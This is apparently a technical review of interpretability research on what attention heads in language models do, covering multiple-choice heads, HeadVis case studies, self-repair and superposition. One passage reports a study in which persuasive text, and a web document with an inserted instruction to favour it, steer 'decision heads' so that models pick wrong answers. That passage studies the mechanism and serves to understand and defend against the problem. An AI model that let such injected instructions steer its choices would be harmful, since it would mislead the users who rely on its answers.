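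To find the components responsible, the researchers calculated the direct effect of every head and MLP on the score of the right letter and subtracted its average effect on all four letters. As with the IOI comparison prompts, the subtraction removes whatever makes the model answer with a letter at all. Over 128 prompts, 45 components accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect, and 32 of them were heads. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the correct letter for the first question.

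The 32 heads fall into rough groups by where they attend from the last token. Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right answer. Other heads spread their attention about equally over all four labels, attend to one fixed label whatever the answer is, or attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. Head 40.62, a correct letter head, has the largest direct effect in the model. Its total effect is clearly smaller, and the researchers have no satisfying explanation for the difference.

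A label comes before its option, and the model processes text from left to right, so the vector at "B" can't contain information about the text of option B. Information about which answer is right must therefore come mainly from the query. Lieberum and colleagues traced it to heads they call content gatherers, which attend from the last token to the text of the right answer. One of these is the layer-24 head whose effect runs mostly through later heads. The content gatherers help form the query that the correct letter heads use to pick a label.

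### Three dimensions for four labels

To find out what this query contains, the researchers collected the keys at the four labels and the query at the last token for 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its average over the prompts and its deviation from that average. With q̄ and k̄ for the averages and Δq and Δk for the deviations, the match between a query and a key is

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + Δq · k̄ + q̄ · Δk + Δq · Δk

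The terms with k̄ are the same for every label, so they can't favour one label over another. Of the other two terms, only Δq · Δk carried much information about which label was right.

The researchers then found that the three directions in which the deviations vary most capture 65 to 80 per cent of the variance, depending on the head. Attention patterns recomputed from these directions alone worked as well as the originals when inserted into the model. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the cluster of the correct letter. The queries are less clearly separated than the keys, perhaps because the model's predictions are sometimes uncertain.

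Any four points fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so any head that distinguishes four labels could produce this three-dimensional result. The result does show that the heads need only a four-way distinction on these prompts.

### Relabelled options

The three directions could distinguish four letters or four places in a list. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the directions represent "Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the directions they had found on the original prompts.

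Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the opening sentence about an intelligent AI. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three directions still recovered a third to half of the loss. The researchers conclude from this partial recovery that the heads track both an option's position in the list and the specific letters A to D.

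With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly even without any intervention, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute. In the cases the researchers looked at, these heads paid almost no attention to the numbers. However, to avoid tokenization problems, the researchers also had to write the labels as "1:" instead of "(1)" and replace "Answer: (" with a phrase about the correct number. The failure could come partly from this new wording.

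The vectors are consistent with a mixed account. The key for the second label points in roughly the same direction whatever the label is, but the deviation is smaller for random letters than for A to D, and smallest for numbers. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen far more lists labelled A, B, C, D than lists labelled X, P, B, G. The labels appear at different token positions in different questions, which partly rules out that the heads simply attend to a fixed position.

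None of these altered prompts is natural text, since each still has a question, four labelled options and a request for an answer. Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same heads using synthetic questions about which option matches a given word, which extends the result to multiple choice that requires no factual knowledge. They state that they have no evidence about what the heads do in general text prediction, and that the heads might have a broader function that includes answering such questions.

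### Multiple-choice heads in other models

Later work supports the idea that models first choose a list position and then look up its label. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to read the correct option from the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They then reassigned the letters, keeping the options in the same order, and tested the classifiers without retraining them. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the classifiers still identified the correct option's position but not its new letter. In late layers, close to the point where the model answers, they identified the new letter but no longer the position.

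That sequence fits a query that represents "the third item" better than one that represents "the letter C". But shuffling the letters substantially changed the arrangement of the label vectors in Qwen3-8B, while in the Llama model the arrangement depended more on the order of the list. The extent to which a head like 40.62 tracks position or letters may therefore vary between models. Wong and colleagues studied the residual stream, not single heads, so their results can't settle the question for Chinchilla.

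A similar group of heads is involved when models give in to persuasion. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave four families of open models factual questions with four options, preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In the persuasive run, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from the neutral run. Only a few heads in the middle layers restored much of the probability of the right answer. In their Llama 3 model, head 17.24 had the largest effect.

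These "decision heads" copy the label of whichever option they attend to, so a persuasive passage can change the model's answer just by redirecting their attention. The outputs of head 17.24 again form a tetrahedron with one corner per option, and successful persuasion moves the output from one corner to another. The researchers found the same mechanism when models chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an inserted instruction to favour it.

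Similar heads appear across models and two kinds of question, which is good evidence that they aren't a quirk of MMLU. But both tasks ask for a letter from A to D, and the four corners follow from the four options, as they did in Chinchilla. Sun and colleagues also kept only the cases in which the persuasion had worked. A head that seems to choose between options on these prompts could be doing something much more general on text without options.

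### How HeadVis examines a head

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to look for such general behaviour, by starting from a broad dataset instead of a task. Working through a head with it usually involves four steps:

1. **Choosing a head.** A plot shows all heads by simple measures of their attention, such as an induction score computed on ordinary text. Heads at the extremes are often easier to interpret.
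2. **Reading passages.** The tool shows the passages in which the head attends most strongly to some earlier token. The Luger and colleagues code release also samples weaker passages, in ten bands of strength, and ignores attention to the first token.
3. **Looking for clusters.** The tool takes pairs of tokens for which the head writes a large output, and plots the query, key and output vectors along the directions in which they vary most (principal components). Separate clusters suggest separate jobs.
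4. **Attributing attention to features.** The tool breaks down the head's attention score for a pair of tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token.

The attribution method comes from an earlier Anthropic paper. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that the score before the softmax is a product of the residual streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

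attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + remaining terms

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is at the query position and uᵢ is its direction, while bⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for feature j at the key position. W_QK is the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The remaining terms cover constant biases and anything the features don't capture. Suppose a feature for "about to answer a question" has activity 2, a feature for "correct answer" has activity 3, and the head's weights give this pair a value of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

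Kamath and colleagues point out that this explains the score but not the attention, because the softmax makes each token's attention depend on the other tokens' scores. A token with a modest score can receive nearly all of a head's attention if every other token scores lower. Luger and colleagues treat the clusters only as a source of hypotheses, since vectors can differ along directions that don't affect the attention.

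HeadVis also measures only what a head attends to, reads and writes, not how much the model's loss depends on the head. The table lists the four Claude 3.5 Haiku heads in the paper.

| Head | What a narrow test suggests | What broad text or further tests add | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy induction | continues repeated tokens | also matches rhyming line endings | special case of a wider role |
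| Answer selection | finds the right option | copies other content marked as relevant | probably a special case of a wider role |
| Line width | measures the length of lines | joins split years and split words | several unrelated roles |
| Same-set suppression | attends to the city that doesn't belong | many examples that don't clearly fit | real mechanism, part of the behaviour |

### The head that matches rhymes

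The fuzzy induction head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In the same text, it also performs ordinary induction, attending from the "'m" of a repeated "I'm" to the token that followed the earlier "I'm".

This head differs from a standard induction head only in how it matches. Once it has chosen a position, it copies the token there in the same way, and in the rhyming case that token is a line break. Exact induction is therefore a special case of finding a place where something similar came before and copying what followed. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", and first items of different lists. Heads in early layers mostly copy after literal matches, while those in the middle layers do more copying based on similarity.

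Kamath and colleagues found that looser matching can matter even where literal matching seems enough to explain the output. In one example, the prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence, right after a second "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The heads involved could do this by matching the repeated word "Aunt", but they also attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reversed the influence of the aunt-and-uncle feature on where these heads attend, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

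The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this effect. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. They named heads for their role on the prompt in question and don't expect them to have only that role on broader text.

### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues first described the answer-selection heads, using the question "In what year did World War II end?" with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A fairly small group of heads carried the information that the answer was B. At the end of the prompt, a feature that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question matched a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. The researchers tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding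 it to a wrong one, and the results supported it.

These Haiku heads help answer the same kind of question as Chinchilla's correct letter heads, but they attend to later tokens. They attend to the option's text or the line break after it, where the model could already have evaluated the answer, whereas correct letter heads attend to the label before the option. In this respect, the Haiku heads are more like the content gatherers.

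In November 2025, Anthropic researchers later gave the name "answer selection head" to any head that has this mechanism, whether or not it has others. The heads may also have a wider role. In the original analysis, part of their attention to correct answers came from a constant term in the query, which gives them some tendency to attend to such answers even when the text isn't a multiple-choice question.

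Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads in HeadVis and found no multiple-choice questions among the passages with the strongest attention. They did not find this surprising, because such questions make up a small part of the dataset and a model is unlikely to have a whole head just for them. The head attends at least as strongly on a great deal of other text, but it could still be important for multiple choice, since the list includes only the most extreme passages.

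The feature attributions were more useful than the attention patterns, which gave only a vague idea of what the head does, or the principal components, which formed one continuous cloud without clusters. In each of the examples, including a multiple-choice question, a function for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, the head copied content from the token it attended to. Attention to that token came from matching a feature for "this content is relevant" with a feature for "about to produce content of this kind". The researchers' best guess is that the head's one role is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. Selecting an answer would be one instance of this.

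Alternatively, the head may have many separate roles that happen to look alike, because different sets of features are active in each context. For example, the multiple-choice query feature never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. To decide between these possibilities, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that landed nearby. The closest ones marked relevant content in other contexts. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's weights map them close together.

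This is the best evidence for a single role, because it comes from the head's weights rather than a reader's impression of the passages. It also suggests a further test. If the head treats these features as nearly the same, it should sometimes attend to the wrong one when a prompt contains both a correct answer and other content marked as relevant. A head with separate roles should make this mistake less often.

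The description "content marked as relevant" is the weak point, because it is loose enough to cover much of what any copying head does, including the name movers in GPT-2 small. Luger and colleagues concede that they are not fully convinced, that they examined only a handful of examples, and that they have no description precise enough to check against the rest of the dataset. With a more precise description, a person or another model could go through new passages and count the exceptions.

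### The line-width head

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found the line-width heads while studying how Haiku predicts line breaks, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a set number of characters, from 15 to 150. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. To do so, it has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Line-width heads attend from one line break to the previous one, which lets the model measure the line between them.

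The prompts are synthetic, but the task is common in training data such as source code, emails and court rulings. When the researchers deleted the part of the residual stream that represents the character count, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. That part of the stream is therefore quite specific to the task. The result doesn't show that the heads are equally specific, because a head can write other information in other directions.

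Gurnee and colleagues had already looked at some of their heads on broader text. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@", a marker in records of code changes, where the count may need to start after the marker. The researchers used this extension of the heads' known role to predict that inserting "@@" into the ordinary prose of the narrow prompts would disrupt the model's line-break predictions, and it did. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, but a few, mostly from code, sharply reduced the probability of a line break. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower that probability more.

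HeadVis turned up something less closely related. Luger and colleagues found three behaviours in one of the line-width heads:

- **Line breaks.** It attends from a line break to an earlier one, as in the original study.
- **Years.** Haiku splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words.** It attends from later pieces of long words to earlier ones, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

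These behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw, and formed distinct clusters in the principal components of the queries, keys and outputs. Split words are probably much more common in web text than lines of a fixed width, so measuring lines may be a minor part of what the head does, though the researchers did not count how often each occurs.

The evidence somewhat favours treating years and split words as separate jobs, although in both the head links the pieces of something that the model has broken up. The two form separate clusters, and the features that the head's weights place closest to a year feature are all about years. The researchers also put different years into one fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A head that only joined neighbouring pieces should also have attended strongly for 1987 to 1999.

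Only a template with one changing slot revealed the cut-off at 1986. The attention patterns and feature attributions were both consistent with a rule that covers all thousand years. Examples from broad text can show that a behaviour exists, but they are poorly suited to finding its limits, because the sample may not include cases just outside them.

An attention head can perform unrelated functions more easily than a single neuron can. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later components also need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its different uses. A head writes in many directions and can use separate ones for years and line breaks. Luger and colleagues propose, but have not yet carried out, a stricter test of their conclusion, in which they would construct three heads that each perform one of the behaviours and check that together they reproduce the original head.

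### The same-set suppression head

The last of the four heads attends mostly between places, people and teams, but in a puzzling way. In one passage, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. To investigate, Luger and colleagues wrote short sentences with one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

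They then generated 185 sentences from the template "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with four cities from the country and one from elsewhere. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

This happens because the head's query and key weights make the similarity between a country and its own cities negative. In the residual stream, they are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). After the weights are applied, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero. A match therefore lowers the head's attention, which gives the head its name.

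When the researchers returned to the passages from the dataset, many did not clearly fit the label, despite the score of 98 per cent and the mechanism in the weights, which together would normally be strong evidence for it. Some passages were not about places, and others showed attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The researchers think they have found only part of what the head does with places, and that their explanation is incomplete even for those examples.

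One of the confusing passages did fit the pattern. The same-set head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a", so the same-set head was comparing Ivory Coast with Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

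A survey that sorts attention by the tokens involved, like the one for head 1.4, would have missed this, because nothing about the word "a" suggests a country. Some of the other passages that don't seem to fit may have similar explanations. But when the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with each of the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but less than a third of the original. Something besides a mismatch between countries must have made the attention from "Ivory" so strong.

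The tests of this head also examine only where it attends, not what it writes when it finds the item that doesn't belong or whether the model's predictions depend on the head.

### One role, several roles or part of a role

The line-width and answer-selection heads show two ways a task can mislead. Calling the answer-selection head a multiple-choice head would be roughly right but too narrow. The line-width head's role in wrapping text, however, gives no reason to expect it to do anything with the year 1776.

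The same-set head is different, because "part of the behaviour" describes how much the researchers know, not how the head is organised. Its other examples might follow a broader rule that also covers the cities, or they might reflect unrelated functions. The answer-selection head could also change category if researchers examined its examples more closely and replaced the loose description with several precise ones.

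Luger and colleagues argue that some methods split a behaviour like copying or succession into many units when it may be better to treat it as one. An example is He and colleagues' replacement for attention layers, in which each unit writes in one direction. Luger and colleagues think a good decomposition would divide the line-width head into three units and leave the answer-selection head whole. No existing method has been shown to do this, and they suspect that some single roles are so complex that they will be hard to describe even after researchers isolate them.

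Four heads are also too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Two of them came from earlier studies of particular tasks, and the researchers chose the line-width head as an example because its behaviours are so clearly distinct. But they found it without much searching and expect there are more like it.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that Neuronpedia had run HeadVis on the Pile for 37 open models, with pages for more than 36,000 heads. The models include some from the Gemma 3 family, one of the four in which Sun and colleagues found decision heads. Reading what a decision head attends to on the Pile could quickly show whether choosing between labelled options is its main role or one case of something broader. Removing the head on the same text would then show how much that role matters.

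## What a result on one task supports about a head in general

Saying that a head is "for" a task can mean at least four things, from modest to sweeping. Each stronger claim needs evidence beyond what supports the weaker ones.

### Four claims about a head

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matters here | changing the head changes the output on these prompts | replacing its output on the prompts, with a stated replacement and measure | S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small |
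| It does the same elsewhere | it performs the same operation wherever the pattern occurs in text | the same test on natural examples in varied wording | agreement head 13.7 of Pythia-1b, with exceptions |
| It is mainly for this | the pattern accounts for more than half of its overall effect | its effect on unselected text, divided by pattern | head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, for its direct effect |
| It is only for this | it has no other function | a wide search that finds nothing else, and a test in which this operation alone reproduces the whole effect | no clear example |

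A head that matters on a set of prompts may depend on something all the prompts happen to share. For example, the position signal in the IOI circuit depends heavily on the word "and" between the two names.

A head may perform the same task throughout a corpus, yet other behaviors may account for more of its overall effect, because a task's contribution also depends on how often the relevant pattern occurs. For example, succession accounts for less than half of the loss reduction from head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B on the Pile.

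A head that mainly performs one function can also have another that is rare but decisive where it occurs. For example, a head might owe 95 per cent of its effect to copying names and the rest to completing web addresses. Explaining why the model completed a particular address would then require knowing about the second function.

The claim that a head has only one function is the hardest to support because it rules out every other function. If someone reads n random passages and finds no second function, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it appears in fewer than about 3/n of passages. After 300 passages, it could still appear in about 1 in 100. This bound assumes that the reader would recognise the function when it appeared. For example, few readers would have guessed that the same-set suppression head was comparing countries when it attended from "Ivory" to "a".

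Narrow tasks can still be useful because, like fruit flies in biology, they offer a case simple enough to work out in detail. Someone who wants to know how a transformer can keep track of a repeated name doesn't need to know what the same heads do in a recipe. The problem arises when people assume that a label based on one template also describes what the head does on other text.

Some researchers prefer to train a small model on the narrow task alone, so that a study of the task covers everything the model was trained to do. But such a model may solve the task differently from one trained on ordinary text.

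### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

Researchers often read examples to go from finding that a head matters on one task to describing what it does in general, but an experiment on BERT shows that this method can be badly misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neurons from the model's last layer and read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated each one most strongly.

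Neuron 221 responded most to different kinds of sentences in different datasets, although the model was the same. In questions from Quora, its top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Any one of these lists, seen alone, would have seemed to show what the neuron responds to in general.

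To see how easily such patterns arise, the researchers also read the top sentences for random directions in the model's vector space, and sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Across the four datasets, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

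Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region, which a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in a new dataset. Readers probably also saw some patterns that weren't there, since they differed widely in how many they found.

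Some neurons did have a consistent meaning across all four datasets. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The study concerned neurons and involved no interventions on the model, so it gives no reason to doubt an ablation result on a template. But it is a reason not to describe a head from its most striking examples, even when they come from broad text. Wikipedia and novels are both natural text, yet examples from each led to a different wrong interpretation. A survey of OpenWebText could mislead in the same way, because it is also a single dataset.

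Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. Their use of random directions also suggests a useful control for heads. Researchers could mix the weights of several heads at random and check how often readers find a convincing theme in what the mixture attends to.

### Whether induction heads are mainly for induction

Researchers have disagreed about whether the heads called induction heads "primarily" do induction. Those who think they do rely largely on informal observation of the heads on many random passages. Sceptics reply that the standard account, which did poorly in Redwood Research's tests on OpenWebText, describes only a small part of what the heads do.

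The two sides partly mean different things by "induction head". *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes a behavioural definition, which covers any head that continues repeated patterns, from a mechanistic one, which covers heads that work as the standard account describes. A head that continues patterns by a more complicated route, such as matching several earlier tokens, fits only the behavioural definition.

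Redwood's results are evidence against the mechanistic description, but not evidence that the head has a second function. If researchers call a neuron a golden retriever detector and later find that it responds to floppy ears on any dog, their description was wrong, but the neuron still has one function.

The later tests by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cover all tokens, so they come closer to settling whether the two heads primarily do induction. Induction, including longer matches, explained just over half of the two heads' effect, and parroting added less than a fifth. Induction in this broad sense is therefore probably their main function, though by a modest margin and in a model with only two layers.

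For many purposes, a study can treat a head that mostly does induction as an induction head, though this will be slightly wrong on ordinary text. Treating Haiku's line-width head as purely a line-width head could be a much larger mistake, because most of its effect may come from years and split words.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

Copy scores and successor scores depend less on datasets, any of which can mislead. They use a head's weights to show what the head would write if it attended to a given token.

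Elhelo and Geva extended this to the whole vocabulary, using nearly the same calculation as *Successor Heads* but without the first MLP. They set the cut-off for counting a head after comparing real heads with randomly initialised ones, the kind of control that the BERT experiment calls for.

In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva's method identified all the name movers and negative name movers as heads that copy or suppress names, along with 25 heads with similar abilities that earlier analyses had not reported. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these additional heads may work in circuits for related tasks. Some may also copy or suppress names only weakly, since the method's cut-off is loose. In either case, many more heads can copy names than use that ability on IOI prompts.

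The weights showed additional functions for every head that earlier studies had named. This is evidence against the claim that a head has only one function, and it doesn't depend on the choice of text.

A head's weights predict what it writes reasonably well on short prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's weight-based score and its output was 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.45 to 0.49 for matching companies to products and works to locations. The prompts end with the relevant word, however, so the head does not have to find it earlier in the text.

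Removing the heads gave similar evidence. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the top name-copying heads cut accuracy on a name-copying task from 100 to 24 per cent, while accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 90 per cent. Zeroing random heads had no effect. The heads for turning adjectives into comparatives were less specific. Zeroing them cut accuracy from 91 to 20 per cent on comparatives and from 92 to 63 per cent on the unrelated tasks. These tests used simple prompts such as "The capital of France is", so they too show that the heads matter on a template.

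Elhelo and Geva also used the weights to look for functions that nobody had listed. For each head, they took the 30 tokens whose vectors it stretches most and, for each of those, the five tokens it promotes most. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe any pattern, and it found one for 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One such pattern was going from a period of time to a longer one, such as from day to month and from month to year. When human readers checked the results, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed 80 per cent of the time.

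This gives a good list of candidates, but the method, like the successor score, leaves out the QK circuit. It also misses functions that can't be described as pairs of single tokens, such as those that depend on position or on idioms. Better methods could cover both.

A head's weights can show that it is able to do something, and sometimes several things, but finding out how often each is needed requires counting cases in the text. Head 12.0 has the same weights whether the model is processing a calendar or a novel, but succession will account for much more of the head's effect on the calendar. Whether a head is *mainly* for something therefore depends on both the head and the text.

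### When a head scores low on web text

It is just as risky to infer that a head does little because it has almost no effect on average loss over web text. The head could have a large effect on a rare pattern, or help and harm equally. It could also have a duplicate, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that in that case only removing both has a large effect.

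Self-repair produces low scores too, and Rushing and Nanda measured how common it is on natural text. They define it as

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

One study ran Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens from the Pile and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head adds directly to the logit. If a head adds 0.5 directly and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model made up the other 0.3.

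An average over all tokens mixes a head's meaningful effects with noise. The researchers therefore also examined each head on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest (20,000 out of a million). Many heads in the later layers of several models were self-repaired on these tokens. This selection may make self-repair look stronger than it usually is, because it favours tokens that other components also predict strongly.

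The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still made the model somewhat worse. On single tokens, the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of removing the head.

Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

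change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems unnecessary, although no other component has replaced it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as rough.

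The rescaling depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the residual stream shrank in 91 per cent of cases with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. A low score from zero ablation is therefore especially hard to interpret.

Much of the other repair resembles what the negative name movers do on IOI sentences. Some MLP neurons normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

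Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits can mostly still work despite self-repair, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stay near the top even when their scores are greatly reduced. A cut-off is more likely to misclassify borderline heads. They also note, without giving figures, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If so, a low score is better evidence that a head is unimportant when it is one of these than when it is a name mover.

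Reporting a head's direct effect alongside the effect of removing it would expose many of the misleading cases. If the direct effect is large but the removal effect is small, the rest of the model can compensate for the head's absence. If both effects are small, that is better evidence that the head does little on that text, though it could still act mainly through later heads that other heads can replace.

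In the same study, the researchers saw GPT-2 small's backup name movers move names on general text while the regular name movers were intact. They don't say how often, but this is another reason to doubt that "backup" describes what the heads are for.

### Whether the head is the right unit

All four claims assume that a head has its own function. Several heads could instead share one function, and each head could contribute to several functions, which researchers call attention superposition.

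In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for the attention layers of an 18-layer model, with 100,000 features in each replacement. Each feature moved one kind of information, using its own weighted mix of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. A second version, in which each feature could use only one head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and these features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

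A more flexible replacement should fit better anyway, so the difference in fit alone is weak evidence. The odd links between tokens are stronger evidence, because they suggest that forcing a function into one head adds material that isn't part of that function. Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary and call this result a moderate update towards superposition.

Induction seems to be a partial exception, because the features for it relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads. He and colleagues also describe induction as mostly done by single heads, and ask why some functions are concentrated in one head while others are spread across heads.

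*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies small transformers whose task is known exactly, using artificial sequences that depend on several independent hidden factors. Some heads specialised, but others shared a factor or contributed to several, even though the models represent the factors in separate parts of the residual stream.

The outputs of all the heads in a layer add up, and the task constrains only the sum. If the heads must add a total of 1 to the residual stream for some factor, two heads can supply 0.7 and 0.3, or 1.4 and −0.4. Both models make the same predictions, but the second head looks helpful in one and harmful in the other. The study shows that this can happen even when the computations are perfectly separate, but not how often it happens in language models.

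A decomposition of a small but real language model gives similar evidence. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. They trained the pieces so that only a few are needed on any input and removing any combination of the others does little harm. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, even for attention to the previous token, one of the functions that researchers most readily assign to single heads.

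The right unit of analysis may also be smaller than a head. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the weights of name mover 9.6 into independent directions and assigns them different functions, including one that tracks which entities stand out and one connected with the start of a sequence.

Whether a function looks general can depend on the size of the unit studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for pairs of tasks and found that the shared part consisted overwhelmingly of MLP blocks, while heads appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task. Heads may be more task-specific, but the difference could also come from unit size, because an MLP block contains all the neurons of a layer and two tasks can easily use the same block without using the same neurons.

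If removing a head changed the output, that result holds whether or not heads are the right unit of analysis. Claims about what a head is for need more care, because "head 12.0 is mainly for succession" and "succession is mainly the work of head 12.0" are separate claims. If a function is spread over five heads, it could be the main function of each one even though none of them does most of it.

### Published labels as an answer key

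Researchers have recently started using labels from narrow tasks as the standard for judging AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives 20 prompts and a list of circuit components, runs its own experiments and describes what each component does. GPT-5 then matches these descriptions to those in published studies. Two of the six test cases are IOI circuits, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M.

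The agent did fairly well, but Claude could already list the GPT-2 circuit's heads and their roles from memory, with a few mistakes, such as placing head 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. Adding heavy noise to the experimental results made the agent perform much worse, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

The published labels were also a problem. Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head in their IOI circuit, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples from the Pile and found that, ignoring attention to the start marker, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may still describe the head's role on IOI sentences, but an agent that tested the head more widely and reported what it found would lose marks.

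Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their QK circuits or their OV circuits should hardly change the model's predictions. The published IOI groups scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean that heads resemble their own group more than other groups.

The swap results support the published groups of heads, but only on the 40 IOI prompts the researchers used. Running the same swaps on text from the Pile would show which groups also apply outside the task.
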